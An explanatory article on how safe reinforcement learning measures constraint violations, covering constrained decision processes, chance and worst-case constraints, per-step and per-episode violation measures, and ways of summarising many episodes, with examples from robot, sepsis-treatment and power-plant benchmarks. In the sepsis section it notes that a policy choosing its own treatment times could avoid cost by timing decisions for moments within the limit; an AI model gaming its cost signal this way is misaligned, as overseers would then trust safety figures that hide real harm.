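# Measuring how much a reinforcement learning policy violates safety constraints

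## Constraints, costs and tolerances in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts over time towards behaviour that scores well. Researchers have applied it to games, robots, data-centre cooling and the fine-tuning of language models. Some behaviour is unacceptable however well it scores, so safe reinforcement learning, a branch of the field, adds constraints, which are limits that the program should stay within. Measuring a program's safety then means measuring how much it breaks those limits. There are several ways to do this, and they can give different results about which of two programs is safer.

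### The basic terms

A hospital robot might carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. Ten times a second it reads its *state*, which consists of its position, its speed and where the people around it are. It then picks an *action*, such as turning left or slowing down. The state changes, partly by chance because people walk about, and the robot receives a *reward*, such as a small positive number for progress and a large one on arrival. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state, and *agent* here means a trained policy under test. An *episode* is one run of the policy, from the pharmacy door until delivery or until time runs out, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

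The same policy can get different returns in different episodes, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average over the episodes the policy could produce. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

### The constrained Markov decision process

To make the robot also keep its distance from people, an engineer could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it comes too close, but would have to guess the right size of penalty. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on a simulated navigation task with side requirements such as staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time. It tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 training runs produced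 a policy that met both and still did the task well. With three requirements, none of the 343 runs did. Policies ignored a requirement when its penalty was low and neglected the task when it was high. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) identifies the underlying problem, which is that nobody can check before training what level of safety a given penalty corresponds to.

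The constrained Markov decision process, for which the usual reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, keeps the two accounts apart. Besides the reward, the environment gives a *cost*, a separate number, at each step that breaches or strains a constraint. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected return and k is the number of constraints. Jᵢ(π) is the expected cumulative cost for constraint i, which is the total of that cost over an episode, averaged over episodes. The *limit* dᵢ is the largest expected cost that the designer will accept. If the hospital robot incurs a cost of 1 at every step it spends within half a metre of a person, and the limit is 25, then at ten steps a second it can spend two and a half seconds per trip that close to people, on average. Among the policies that meet every limit, only the return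 matters, so a policy with an expected cost of 24 is as acceptable as one with 3.

People find these limits hard to choose. Roy and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues (2020) first had to train a policy without constraints to learn what range of costs was normal. Roy and colleagues instead allow only yes-or-no costs, so dividing the expected total by the number of steps gives a share of time, which a person can judge. For example, 25 steps out of 1,000 is 2.5% of the trip.

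The measured violation depends on whether cost is discounted and how the constraint treats starting states. Many papers discount by multiplying the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a close pass at step 100 counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, defines its constraint on discounted cost but reports undiscounted cost in testing. It also requires the constraint to hold from every starting state, whereas *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) averages over starting states. A robot that is dangerous only when it starts at the back door could therefore satisfy the averaged constraint while violating the one that must hold from every starting state.

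An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, but Roy and colleagues note that constrained ones often do not. Suppose the hospital robot can take a slow back corridor at no cost, or a short cut through a crowded waiting room at a cost of 100. With a limit of 25, the best policy may well be to take the short cut at random on one trip in four. This policy complies because its expected cost is exactly 25, even though each trip through the waiting room costs four times the limit.

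### Forms of constraint

Whether that result is tolerable depends on the form of the constraint. Wachi and colleagues list seven forms, and there are others. Two invented policies for the hospital robot illustrate why the form matters. Policy A spends 20 steps too close to people on every trip. Policy B spends none on 95 trips out of 100, and 300 on each of the other five. C is the total cost of one episode.

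| Form | Condition | What counts as a violation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | average of C ≤ 25 | an average above 25 | 20: complies | 15: complies |
| Probability of exceeding a total | P(C > 25) ≤ 1% | more than 1% of episodes costing over 25 | 0%: complies | 5%: violates |
| Probability of any unsafe step | P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ 10% | more than 10% of episodes with an unsafe step | 100%: violates | 5%: complies |
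| Expected cost in the worst outcomes | average of C over the worst 5% of episodes ≤ 25 | a worst-5% average above 25 | 20: complies | 300: violates |
| Condition at every step | cost 0 at every step, with certainty | one unsafe step in any episode | violates | violates |

Policy B is safer when judged by expected total cost or by a constraint on any unsafe step. Policy A is much safer when judged by the probability that total cost exceeds 25 or by the worst outcomes.

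Researchers most often constrain expected total cost, according to Tomilin and colleagues. This cost has the same mathematical structure as the return, so existing training methods need little change. The constraint applies to the policy's average over episodes, so no single episode can violate it. The standing objection, which *SteinGate* (2026) repeats, is that many safe runs can offset a rare catastrophe. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) made the same point about shared resources, where meeting a constraint in expectation does not guarantee a limit on the probability of breaking it.

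Chance constraints limit the probability that an episode violates a stated criterion, and the tolerance δ is the highest probability allowed. The criterion may be a total cost above some amount or any unsafe step at all. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the stricter second criterion and require the robot to stay within a safe set of states for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They argue that a limit on total cost can imply this condition if the cost is chosen suitably, but that the two are not equivalent.

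The probability that at least one step is unsafe is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability that each one is unsafe. That sum is the expected number of unsafe steps, so a policy that keeps the expected number below δ also keeps the probability below δ. The reverse does not hold. Policy B has an unsafe step on only 5% of trips, but it averages 15 unsafe steps per trip. Proving the 5% figure from expected cost would require a policy that averages at most one unsafe step per twenty trips. Wachi and colleagues reasonably call this use of expected cost a conservative approximation.

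The measure of worst outcomes goes by the name of conditional value at risk, or CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) has the usual formula:

CVaR at level α = the minimum over u of { u + E[(C − u)⁺] / (1 − α) }

where E is the average over episodes and (C − u)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds u, or zero. In effect the formula averages the cost over the worst 1 − α of episodes. For policy B at α = 0.95 it gives 300. Readers should check the convention, since Ray and colleagues write α for the worst share itself, so that "α = 0.05" in one paper is "α = 0.95" in another.

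A constraint on every step can be mild, requiring the expected cost at each step to stay below a threshold, or hard, requiring the actual cost to stay below it with certainty. The threshold can change from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues use a changing threshold to connect per-step constraints with limits on total cost. They start with the limit d and subtract each step's cost as it occurs. Because costs are never negative, the episode's total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) builds on the same idea and makes the remaining budget part of the state, so that the policy can behave more carefully after high early costs. The step where the budget runs out may be no worse than the steps before it, so one should not read too much into it.

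Wachi and colleagues observe that policies are usually safer but usually earn less reward when their constraints must hold with certainty.

### Cost, excess and harm

Papers use the word "violation" for different things, including incurring a cost at one step and exceeding a limit on total cost. In an experiment in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), the agent receives a cost of 1 at each step where it "violates a constraint". With a limit of 25 on expected total cost, such a step does not by itself break the limit, which is exceeded only when the average total passes 25.

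The *excess* is the amount by which a cost exceeds its limit, or zero if the cost is within the limit. With a limit of 25, a policy with an expected cost of 40 has an excess of 15, and one with an expected cost of 24 has an excess of zero. Physical quantities, such as height and speed, can also have an excess. In CRAX, the cost for rising too high grows with the height above the threshold, so it reflects the excess at each step. The cost for speeding is a flat 1, so it is the same for a robot slightly over the speed limit as for one at double the limit.

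A policy's cost can also differ from the harm it causes, because costs usually track hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. Ray and colleagues describe safety engineering as the reduction of harm, which in practice means avoiding hazards. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated driving task in which a car earns reward for speed and incurs a cost of 1/H for every step in the oncoming lane, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The car can therefore build up a high cost in an empty oncoming lane without hurting anyone, and it incurs no cost for hitting the slow car ahead in its own lane.

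So a policy with zero cost can still cause harm that the cost function leaves out. Ray and colleagues accept that badly designed costs can produce unsafe agents. They reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, as they do reward functions, and that a rule such as "do not strike a human" should carry over from one task to the next. That seems right, but it does not help anyone interpret a cost figure from a benchmark with hand-written costs.

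### Leaving the limit open

A constrained Markov decision process requires the user to set the limit before training. If the hospital later decides that a limit of 25 was too generous, it has to train the policy again. Boutilier and Lu (2016) introduced budgeted decision processes in *Budget Allocation using Weakly Coupled, Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In these, the policy and its expected return are both functions of the budget, so the user can see the whole trade-off before choosing a budget. They show that the best achievable return never falls as the budget grows, and that the curve is concave, so each further unit of budget adds at most as much return as the one before. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) think this approach is closer to how real limits work, since an operator will often accept a small violation for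 a large gain.

Carrara and colleagues extended the method to continuous states and unknown environments. Their policy takes the budget β as an input. When β falls between the expected costs q₁ and q₂ of two neighbouring options on the trade-off curve, the policy takes the higher-cost option with probability (β − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁). For the back corridor and the waiting room, with β = 25, that probability is 25/100, the same one trip in four as before. One trained model did almost as well as a baseline that needed ten separate training runs.

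The policy trained by Carrara and colleagues kept to its budget in a spoken-dialogue task but not always in a driving task, where a budget of zero still produced an expected cost of about 0.1, or roughly a tenth of the time in the oncoming lane. They attribute this to approximations that made the model's cost estimates too low. A tester therefore has to compare the requested budget with the actual cost at many settings, because compliance at one budget is weak evidence of compliance at another.

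### Judging a policy and judging an algorithm

A hospital buys a trained policy, but research papers mostly compare algorithms, the procedures that produce policies. An algorithm can meet a safety limit on average even if some of its policies exceed it. The *seed* is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, so ten seeds give ten policies from one algorithm. Suppose nine of them have an expected cost of 5 and the tenth has 150. The mean is 19.5, which is under a limit of 25, but one hospital in ten gets a robot at six times the limit. This is the same problem as with policy B, but it arises from averaging over an algorithm's policies.

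Carrara and colleagues average over episodes within each seed and plot the spread between seeds, so their intervals show how reliably the algorithm learns but not how much one policy varies between episodes. Tomilin and colleagues use 128 test episodes and ten seeds. They chose ten seeds after finding that their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that.

An algorithm may also violate constraints during training even if its final policy does not. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues contrast methods that violate constraints while learning but produce a compliant policy with methods that add a safety layer and can learn a task without violations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists safety during training and safety in deployment as separate notions, and Ray and colleagues score the two separately in their Safety Gym benchmark. Algorithms that learn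 from recorded data cause no violations during training because they don't interact with the environment, but this doesn't show how the resulting policy will behave.

Theoretical guarantees can also apply to the algorithm. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the initial policy is safe, then with high probability every policy over a set number of updates stays within a bounded distance of its limit. The bound shrinks as the algorithm runs more episodes per update, down to a floor that depends on the bias in its estimates. They ran a version of the algorithm on a humanoid robot and a small drone, and acknowledge that this version does not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

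## Measuring violation within one episode

An episode produces a series of readings, one per step, and a violation measure turns that series into a number. For the hospital robot, the readings might be its speed, recorded ten times a second, with a limit of 1.0 m/s. Some measures depend on how often the robot exceeds the limit, and others on how fast it goes or how long it stays above the limit.

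### From one step to a whole episode

Let xₜ be the reading at step t, h the threshold it should not exceed, and T the number of steps in the episode. The simplest score for a step is a binary cost cₜ, which is 1 if xₜ is above h and 0 otherwise. The alternative is the excess, eₜ = max(0, xₜ − h), which has the same units as the reading. If the robot's speed threshold is 1 m/s, moving at 1.1 m/s gives a cost of 1 and an excess of 0.1 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, the cost is still 1, but the excess is 0.6 m/s. For a reading that should not fall below a threshold, such as the distance to the nearest person, the excess is max(0, h − xₜ).

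Three invented episodes of 100 steps illustrate what happens when a tester combines the steps. The robot travels at 1.1 m/s on four separate steps in trace X, at 1.6 m/s on one step in trace Y, and at 1.1 m/s on three consecutive steps in trace Z. It keeps to the limit on all other steps.

| Measure | Formula | X | Y | Z | Safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe step | largest cₜ | 1 | 1 | 1 | all equal |
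| Count of unsafe steps | Σ cₜ | 4 | 1 | 3 | Y, Z, X |
| Unsafe share of time | Σ cₜ / T | 4% | 1% | 3% | Y, Z, X |
| Summed excess (m/s) | Σ eₜ | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Z, X, Y |
| Peak excess (m/s) | largest eₜ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | X and Z, then Y |
| Longest unsafe run | most consecutive steps with cₜ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | X and Y, then Z |

Each trace is the worst on at least one measure. Y has the fewest unsafe steps but the largest summed excess and the highest peak. Z has the smallest summed excess but the longest run.

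The best measure depends on how the harm occurs. For a collision, the peak matters most, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed and is about twice as high at 1.6 m/s as at 1.1 m/s. For an overheating motor that cools between bursts, the longest run matters more, and Z is the worst of the three. Multiplying the summed excess by the step length of 0.1 seconds gives the extra distance the robot covered by speeding, which is 4 cm for X, 6 cm for Y and 3 cm for Z.

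The count, the summed excess and the longest run all depend on how often the tester takes a reading. At twenty readings a second instead of ten, the same movement in trace X could produce eight unsafe steps. Converting steps to seconds or dividing by the length of the episode solves most of this problem, but neither helps if the readings are so far apart that the burst in trace Y falls between two of them.

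### Signed margins in temporal logic

The excess is zero whenever the robot keeps to the limit, so under a limit of 1 m/s it is the same for a robot that peaks at 0.99 m/s and one that peaks at 0.5 m/s. A signed margin, defined as h − xₜ for an upper limit and xₜ − h for a lower one, distinguishes them. The margin is positive while the robot is within the limit and negative when the robot violates it. At their fastest, the two robots have margins of 0.01 and 0.5 m/s.

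Signed margins are standard in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what happens over time. A monitoring program works out the margin of a whole rule, called its *robustness*, from the margins of its parts. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, a benchmark for robot arms, use the usual definitions:

- "always" takes the smallest margin over the episode
- "and" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger
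- "not" reverses the sign
- "if a, then b" takes the larger of b's margin and a's margin with its sign reversed.

For the rule "the speed always stays below 1.0 m/s", the margin is −0.1 for traces X and Z and −0.6 for trace Y. When the margin is negative, its size equals the peak excess. Like the peak, it is therefore the same for one bad step as for a hundred equally bad ones.

Margins are harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. Suppose a robot must stay below 1.0 m/s when it is within 2 m of a person, and it passes someone at a distance of 1.9 m and a speed of 1.6 m/s. The distance condition has a margin of 0.1 m and the speed limit has a margin of −0.6 m/s. The rule's margin is the larger of −0.1 and −0.6, which is −0.1. The negative sign correctly shows that the robot broke the rule, but the 0.1 is only the extra distance, in metres, that would have exempted it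 from the speed limit. A reader could easily mistake this value for mild speeding.

Fan and colleagues have to compare newtons with millimetres and degrees, so they divide each violation by a scale of its own:

d = min(1, max(0, −ρ) / |s − h|)

Here ρ is the margin of the rule over the episode, h is the threshold, and s is a level they regard as clearly severe, usually twice the threshold. If contact force is limited to 200 newtons (N), a peak of 201 N gives d = 0.005, 300 N gives 0.5, and 400 N or more gives 1. An episode's score is the largest d among its rules, and the average score over episodes is their Violation Severity Index.

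### Time over a limit and distance over it

Medicine needs both kinds of measure because a patient can be harmed by a short, extreme abnormality or by a long, moderate one. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that treat simulated sepsis patients for 96 hours by adjusting oxygen, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Its simulator is built from the records of real intensive-care patients. The main safety reading is blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues get too little blood, and its limit is 4.0 mmol/L.

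They compute four figures from each lactate curve:

- *safe time*, the percentage of the 96 hours with lactate below the limit
- *violation duration*, the number of hours at or above it
- *peak lactate*, the highest value reached
- *integrated excess*, the area between the curve and the limit wherever the curve is above it, which is summed excess in continuous time.

Wang and colleagues report these measures separately rather than merging them into one score. There are in effect three measures, because the violation duration is 96 hours minus the safe time. The peak is the lactate value itself, not its excess over the limit, so it also gives some information about patients who never crossed the limit.

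The measures disagree about two versions of one constrained algorithm. The first gives treatment at fixed intervals of 4.8 hours. The second chooses its own intervals, between half an hour and 36 hours. Wang and colleagues trained a separate policy of each kind for each of 70 test patients, with these average results:

| Treatment times | Safe time | Violation duration (hours) | Peak lactate (mmol/L) | Integrated excess (mmol/L × hours) |
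|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 97.5% | 2.41 | 2.66 | 4.42 |
| Chosen by the policy | 96.0% | 3.84 | 2.54 | 4.02 |

Fixed treatment times look safer by time over the limit, but chosen times look safer by peak and integrated excess. Dividing the integrated excess by that time gives the average excess while lactate was over the limit, which was 1.8 mmol/L with fixed times and 1.0 mmol/L with chosen times.

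We can't tell from these numbers which version is safer. The two durations differ by less than an hour and a half, while the standard deviation between patients is more than 12 hours for both versions, and each policy comes from a single seed. Most patients never crossed the limit. According to Wang and colleagues, a few who began with high lactate account for most of the variation in excess.

Wang and colleagues compute all four test measures on a common time grid that does not depend on when the policy acts. This is a useful precaution because, during training, the algorithm incurs a safety cost only for the patient's condition at the moments when it makes a decision. Lactate could rise above the limit and fall again between two decisions without adding any cost. A policy that chooses its own intervals could even avoid cost by timing its decisions for moments when lactate is within the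 limit.

A measure may cover only one side of a target range, as safe time does for their second set of simulated patients, who have dangerously low blood pressure. The target is a mean arterial pressure between 65 and 80 mmHg, but safe time counts every moment at 65 or above. One group of policies kept the pressure at 81 mmHg on average, above the target, and still got a safe time of 77%. For a pressure x, a signed margin for the full target would be the smaller of x − 65 and 80 − x, which is negative at 81.

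### Brief and lasting violations by robot arms

Fan and colleagues did a much larger study of how long violations last. They recorded 22,500 simulated episodes by 24 policies that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Eighteen policies did tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and nine did kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, with three doing both. Most of these are not strictly reinforcement learning policies. Fan and colleagues list sixteen of the eighteen LIBERO policies as trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to copy examples, and two as trained by reinforcement learning. This difference matters little for the measures, because they need only the recorded episode.

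Fan and colleagues let each policy do its task under the benchmark's normal conditions and scored safety afterwards. Of their eight kinds of rule, three limit contact force to 200 N. The other five prohibit pushing other objects more than 5 mm, tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees, letting it slip, straining a joint, and touching one part of the arm with another. A rule applies only if the task can be done without breaking it, so the tilt rule does not apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, which requires tilting the bottle.

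The fifteen tabletop policies that succeeded in more than 90% of episodes still broke at least one rule in 18 to 28% of episodes. In the kitchens, 38 to 56% of each policy's *successful* episodes contained a violation.

The duration of a violation varied greatly with the kind of rule. These are medians over the episodes in which a policy broke the rule, and a step lasts 0.05 seconds:

| Rule broken | Tabletop: longest run | Tabletop: share of steps | Kitchen: longest run | Kitchen: share of steps |
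|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact force above 200 N | 1 step | 0.8% | 4 steps | 1.6% |
| Other object moved over 5 mm | 42 steps | 31.1% | 47 steps | 19.6% |
| Carried object tilted over 15° | 24 steps | 7.1% | 57 steps | 17.0% |
| Arm touching itself | 20 steps | 5.4% | 8 steps | 2.4% |

Excessive force typically lasted 0.05 to 0.2 seconds, while displacement and tilt lasted one to three seconds. Fan and colleagues conclude that the severity of a force violation is more informative than its duration, while displacement and tilt accumulate over time. Counting unsafe steps would therefore give a hard blow almost no weight compared with the arm nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm.

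The long runs for displacement are partly due to the definition, though. The rule measures an object's distance from its starting position, so an object that the arm pushes once and leaves alone counts as a violation at every later step. In an episode of 100 steps, a push at step 10 gives a run of about 90 steps, while the same push at step 90 gives a run of about 10, so the length of the run mainly reflects how early the push came. By contrast, the arm can straighten a tilted cup, so a long run of tilt violations means that the arm carried on without straightening it.

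The simulator calculates contact once per step, so the short runs for force cannot appear shorter than 0.05 seconds. Fan and colleagues also warn that the simulator smooths out brief impacts, so the measured peaks depend partly on the software.

An obvious way to exclude one-step blips is to require a minimum duration. Fan and colleagues re-scored the same episodes, counting a force violation only if the force stayed above 200 N for at least two steps in a row. This removed 64% of the force violations on the tabletop and 30% of those in the kitchens. It also changed the top-ranked policy in 8 of 15 comparisons, which covered three safety measures in each of five groups of tasks. A minimum duration may well remove simulator noise, but it also removes short, hard impacts. In the speed traces, a two-step minimum would exclude trace Y's burst at 1.6 m/s and count a violation only in trace Z.

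### Yes-or-no costs and hand-made magnitudes

The usual criticism of yes-or-no costs is that they hide the size of a violation. Fan and colleagues make this criticism of yes-or-no verdicts such as those of SafeManip, another robot benchmark. With a ceiling of 200 N, contacts of 201 N and 500 N count alike. In their own results, accounting for severity reverses the order of two policies. In the kitchens, π₀ broke a rule in slightly fewer episodes than GR00T-N1.5 (55.9% against 59.3%), but it had a worse severity index (0.318 against 0.268) because its violations were deeper.

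A yes-or-no cost can also encourage the wrong behaviour in training. Once the robot is over the speed limit, going faster adds no cost, and it may even lower the total cost by ending the unsafe stretch sooner. Training on the count of unsafe steps would favour trace Y over trace Z. The flat cost for speeding in CRAX has this problem.

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) train a policy to adjust a simulated nuclear plant's output to follow electricity demand while keeping two coolant temperatures within limits that change over time. The policy learns from a yes-or-no cost for each limit, which doesn't measure how far the temperature is outside it. For testing, they added a mean distance of violation, based on the gap between the temperature and its limit, and reported it alongside the share of time in violation.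 Their formula adds up gaps over test episodes but doesn't specify how to combine the steps within an episode, so the distance could be a total, an average or a peak.

Mean distance ranked the seven tested policies in the same order as the share of time in violation, but it changed the size of the differences between them. One policy was in violation 8.0% of the time and another 9.2%, but their mean distances were 0.0016 and 0.2611, so the second policy's was about 160 times larger.

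Sun and colleagues trained on a yes-or-no cost because the expected number of unsafe steps bounds the probability of any unsafe step, a result they extend to several constraints. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ for each of K constraints, the whole episode stays within all of them with probability at least 1 − Kδ. For two temperature limits and δ = 0.01, that probability is at least 98%. The condition then allows, on average, one unsafe step per hundred episodes for each limit, and each episode has 2,250 steps.

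An expected excess gives no such guarantee, because an average summed excess of 0.01 degrees is compatible with a tiny violation in every episode. It does limit the probability of a large violation, since the chance that the summed excess reaches some amount a is at most its average divided by a. With an average of 0.01 degrees, at most 1% of episodes can have a summed excess of one degree or more. The yes-or-no cost is the better fit when any breach is a failure, and the excess is better when small breaches are harmless.

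The other main argument for yes-or-no costs is that someone has to make up the magnitudes, even when the constraint involves only one reading. With a speed limit of 1 m/s, six steps at 1.1 m/s have the same summed excess as one step at 1.6 m/s. If the tester squares the excess before adding, it takes 36 steps at 1.1 m/s to match that one step. The speed limit itself gives no reason to prefer either method.

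With several readings, the tester also has to decide how to weigh a violation in one against a violation in another. Wang and colleagues use both approaches. For sepsis, they count how many of three criteria the patient fails at a decision point. For low blood pressure, they add up four graded costs with scales set by hand. A mean arterial pressure of 90 mmHg, which is normal for many healthy adults, costs 0.5 because it is 5 above a threshold of 85 on a scale of 10. An arterial oxygen pressure of 30 mmHg, which is life-threatening, also costs 0.5 because it is halfway between the threshold of 60 and zero. A yes-or-no cost would also make the two equal, at 1 each, but readers are unlikely to take that to mean the conditions are equally bad, as they might with graded costs.

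Fan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They took the factor of two between the force ceiling and the severe level from a standard on contact between robots and people, and they call it a heuristic. They also say that the severe levels for different rules do not represent equal harm. OopsieVerse, another robot benchmark from 2026, converts force, heat and liquid into damage to each object on a scale from 0 to 100, but Fan and colleagues say this requires choosing damage settings by hand for every object. Some events have no useful magnitude, so when the arm touches itself, Fan and colleagues give the episode the maximum severity of 1.

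Yes-or-no costs still require someone to choose a threshold, and the results can depend heavily on that choice. In the kitchen tasks, Fan and colleagues found that an average of 49% of episodes were free of violations with a force ceiling of 200 N, compared with 26% at 100 N and 77% at 500 N. They also tested how much six moderate threshold changes altered the ranking of policies, using a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.81 for rankings by the share of safe episodes and 0.87 for rankings by the severity index. The small advantage of the severity index makes sense because it is graded. A force just above the ceiling adds very little to it but turns a whole episode from safe to unsafe on a yes-or-no count. Changes to the force ceiling still disturbed both rankings considerably.

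The power-plant study uses a yes-or-no cost in training and adds a distance in testing, which is a reasonable compromise for limits of this kind. The cost gives training a target that can be related to a probability. Measuring the distance requires no further episodes, since the tester has already recorded the temperatures.

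## Summarising many episodes in one figure for a policy

A tester who runs a policy for a hundred episodes gets a hundred scores, and papers usually reduce them to one or two figures. Suppose each score is the episode's total cost, with a cost of 1 at every unsafe step. Let Cᵢ be the total for episode i, n the number of episodes and d the limit. These are the usual figures:

- *mean cost*, the average of the Cᵢ
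- *excess of the mean*, the amount by which the mean cost exceeds d, or zero if it doesn't
- *mean of the excesses*, the average over all n episodes of each episode's own excess, max(0, Cᵢ − d)
- *episode violation rate*, the share of episodes that count as violating, either because they contain an unsafe step or because their total is over d
- *mean excess among violating episodes*, the sum of the same excesses divided by the number of episodes over the limit instead of by n
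- *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, often the worst tenth.

The same arithmetic works if the episode score is a summed excess or some other measure of what happened within the episode.

### Two policies with the same mean

Take a limit of 5 and ten test episodes. Policy A has 4 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B has 40 in one episode and none in the other nine. (These are new policies, with smaller numbers than the A and B that illustrated the forms of constraint.)

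| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Safer policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 4 | 4 | equal |
| Excess of the mean | 0 | 0 | equal |
| Mean of the excesses | 0 | 3.5 | A |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 0% | 10% | A |
| Share of episodes with any unsafe step | 100% | 10% | B |
| Mean excess among episodes over the limit | no such episodes | 35 | A |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 4 | 40 | A |

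Each policy has 40 unsafe steps over ten episodes, so both appear to meet a limit of 5 on expected cost. If every unsafe step does the same harm, the policies are equally harmful and the mean cost is the right figure. Policy B is better if the first unsafe step does most of the damage, as when a robot contaminates a sterile room by entering it. Policy A is better if harm begins only after several unsafe steps, as with a motor that can tolerate brief overloads.

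### Averaging first or taking the excess first

The excess of the mean and the mean of the excesses use the same two operations in a different order. The second is never smaller than the first, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For every episode, max(0, Cᵢ − d) is at least Cᵢ − d and at least 0.
2. Averaging over episodes, the mean of the excesses is at least (mean cost − d) and at least 0, so it is at least the larger of the two, which is the excess of the mean.

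The unused allowance of episode i is max(0, d − Cᵢ). Each Cᵢ − d equals the episode's excess minus its unused allowance, so the mean cost minus d equals the mean excess minus the mean unused allowance. For policy B, that is 3.5 − 4.5 = −1. Averaging the costs before comparing them with d lets the unused allowance of nine episodes cancel the tenth episode's 35 unsafe steps over the limit. The gap is the amount that cancels, which is the smaller of the mean excess and the mean unused allowance. It is zero when no episode is over the limit or none is under it.

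Whether this cancelling is acceptable depends on the harm. If the harm is wear on a wheel, nine gentle trips make up for a rough one. If it is time spent too close to patients, nine safe trips do not help the patient on the tenth.

If the designer set a limit on expected cost, a tester who treats a positive mean of the excesses as a violation is applying a stricter constraint. A limit on expected cost allows episodes under the limit to offset episodes over it, and the best policy may rely on this. The hospital robot that took the crowded short cut on one trip in four complied, although it went over the limit by 75 on those trips and its mean of the excesses is 18.75. The mean of the excesses is still worth reporting as extra information about the policy, but not as a test of compliance.

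The order of averaging and taking the excess also matters when averaging over units larger than episodes, such as seeds or training iterations. In the earlier example of ten seeds, the mean over seeds was within the limit, so its excess is zero, but the average of the ten policies' excesses is 12.5. Papers also use different orders when they summarise violations over training. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) sums over training iterations before taking the excess, while Tomilin and colleagues take the excess at each evaluation and then average.

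### How often and by how much

The mean of the excesses is the product of two other figures in the list. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

mean of the excesses = share of episodes over the limit × mean excess among those episodes

For policy B, the mean excess is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5. A policy that goes over the limit half as often as another, but by twice as much each time, therefore has the same mean excess.

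This happened in their experiments on policies that adapt to an unfamiliar task by using the history of their own earlier episodes as input, without further training. Their method, A-Lag, makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely, and strengthens that correction after each episode that goes over budget. They compare it with Safe AD, a similar policy without the correction, and with CDT, an older method that takes a target return and a remaining budget as inputs. In two of their five tasks, a simulated robot runs and incurs cost when it exceeds a hidden speed limit. The per-violation figures for CDT below are the last column divided by the first.

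| Task and method | Episodes over budget | Mean excess among those episodes | Mean of the excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 35.6% | 6 | 2.2 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Ant, CDT | 36.4% | 111 | 40.5 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 12.3% | 20 | 2.5 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8% | 13 | 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah, CDT | 23.9% | 85 | 20.2 |

In Ant, Safe AD and CDT have almost the same violation rate, but CDT's mean excess is about 18 times as large, so the rate alone would make them look about equally safe. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag has a lower mean cost and a lower mean excess than Safe AD, but it goes over budget more often. Kwon and colleagues point out that earlier work on this kind of policy reported only mean cost, and recommend reporting both the violation rate and the mean excess.

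### Averaging over violating episodes alone

The mean excess among violating episodes is risky to report by itself, because it can fall when a policy violates the limit more often. Suppose three of policy B's nine clean episodes now have 6 unsafe steps each, which is 1 over the limit. The total excess rises from 35 to 38, but the number of violating episodes rises from one to four, so the mean excess falls from 35 to 9.5.

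| Measure | Policy B | B with three small violations added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 4 | 5.8 |
| Mean of the excesses | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Share of episodes over the limit | 10% | 40% |
| Mean excess among those episodes | 35 | 9.5 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 40 | 40 |

The changed policy no longer meets even the limit on expected cost. Any new violation smaller than the current average lowers the average. Removing such a violation raises it, so an engineer who fixes the three small violations makes this figure nearly four times worse.

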